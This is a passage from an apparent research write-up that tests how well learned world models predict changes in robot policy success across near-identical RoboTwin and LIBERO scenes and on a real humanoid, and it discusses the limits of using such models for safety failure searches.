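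The third question matters most for a failure search because the search has to find where safe behaviour ends. The team selected 60 pairs of nearly identical RoboTwin scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes, then measured the difference again with new runs. The world models understated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

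This figure partly reflects the choice of scenes, because the test included no pairs chosen because success stayed the same. A model that ignored every change would understate all of them. Understating a change also doesn't always make a policy look safe. In one test in LIBERO, the other physics simulator, success fell from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% in both scenes. Whether the predictions are too high or too low, understating the change can mislead a search by hiding which scene is more dangerous.

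On the real humanoid, the models' predictions of how often each type of failure would occur were off by an average of 9 to 24 percentage points. The team did not repeat the real trials to measure how much of this error was chance, and it tested the boundaries between success and failure only in simulation. All the failures were unfinished tasks, so the models' accuracy in predicting collisions with people is unknown. Engineers can use a world model to suggest dangerous scenes and then check them in a physics simulator, but they shouldn't count the world model's failure-free runs toward a 3/n bound.
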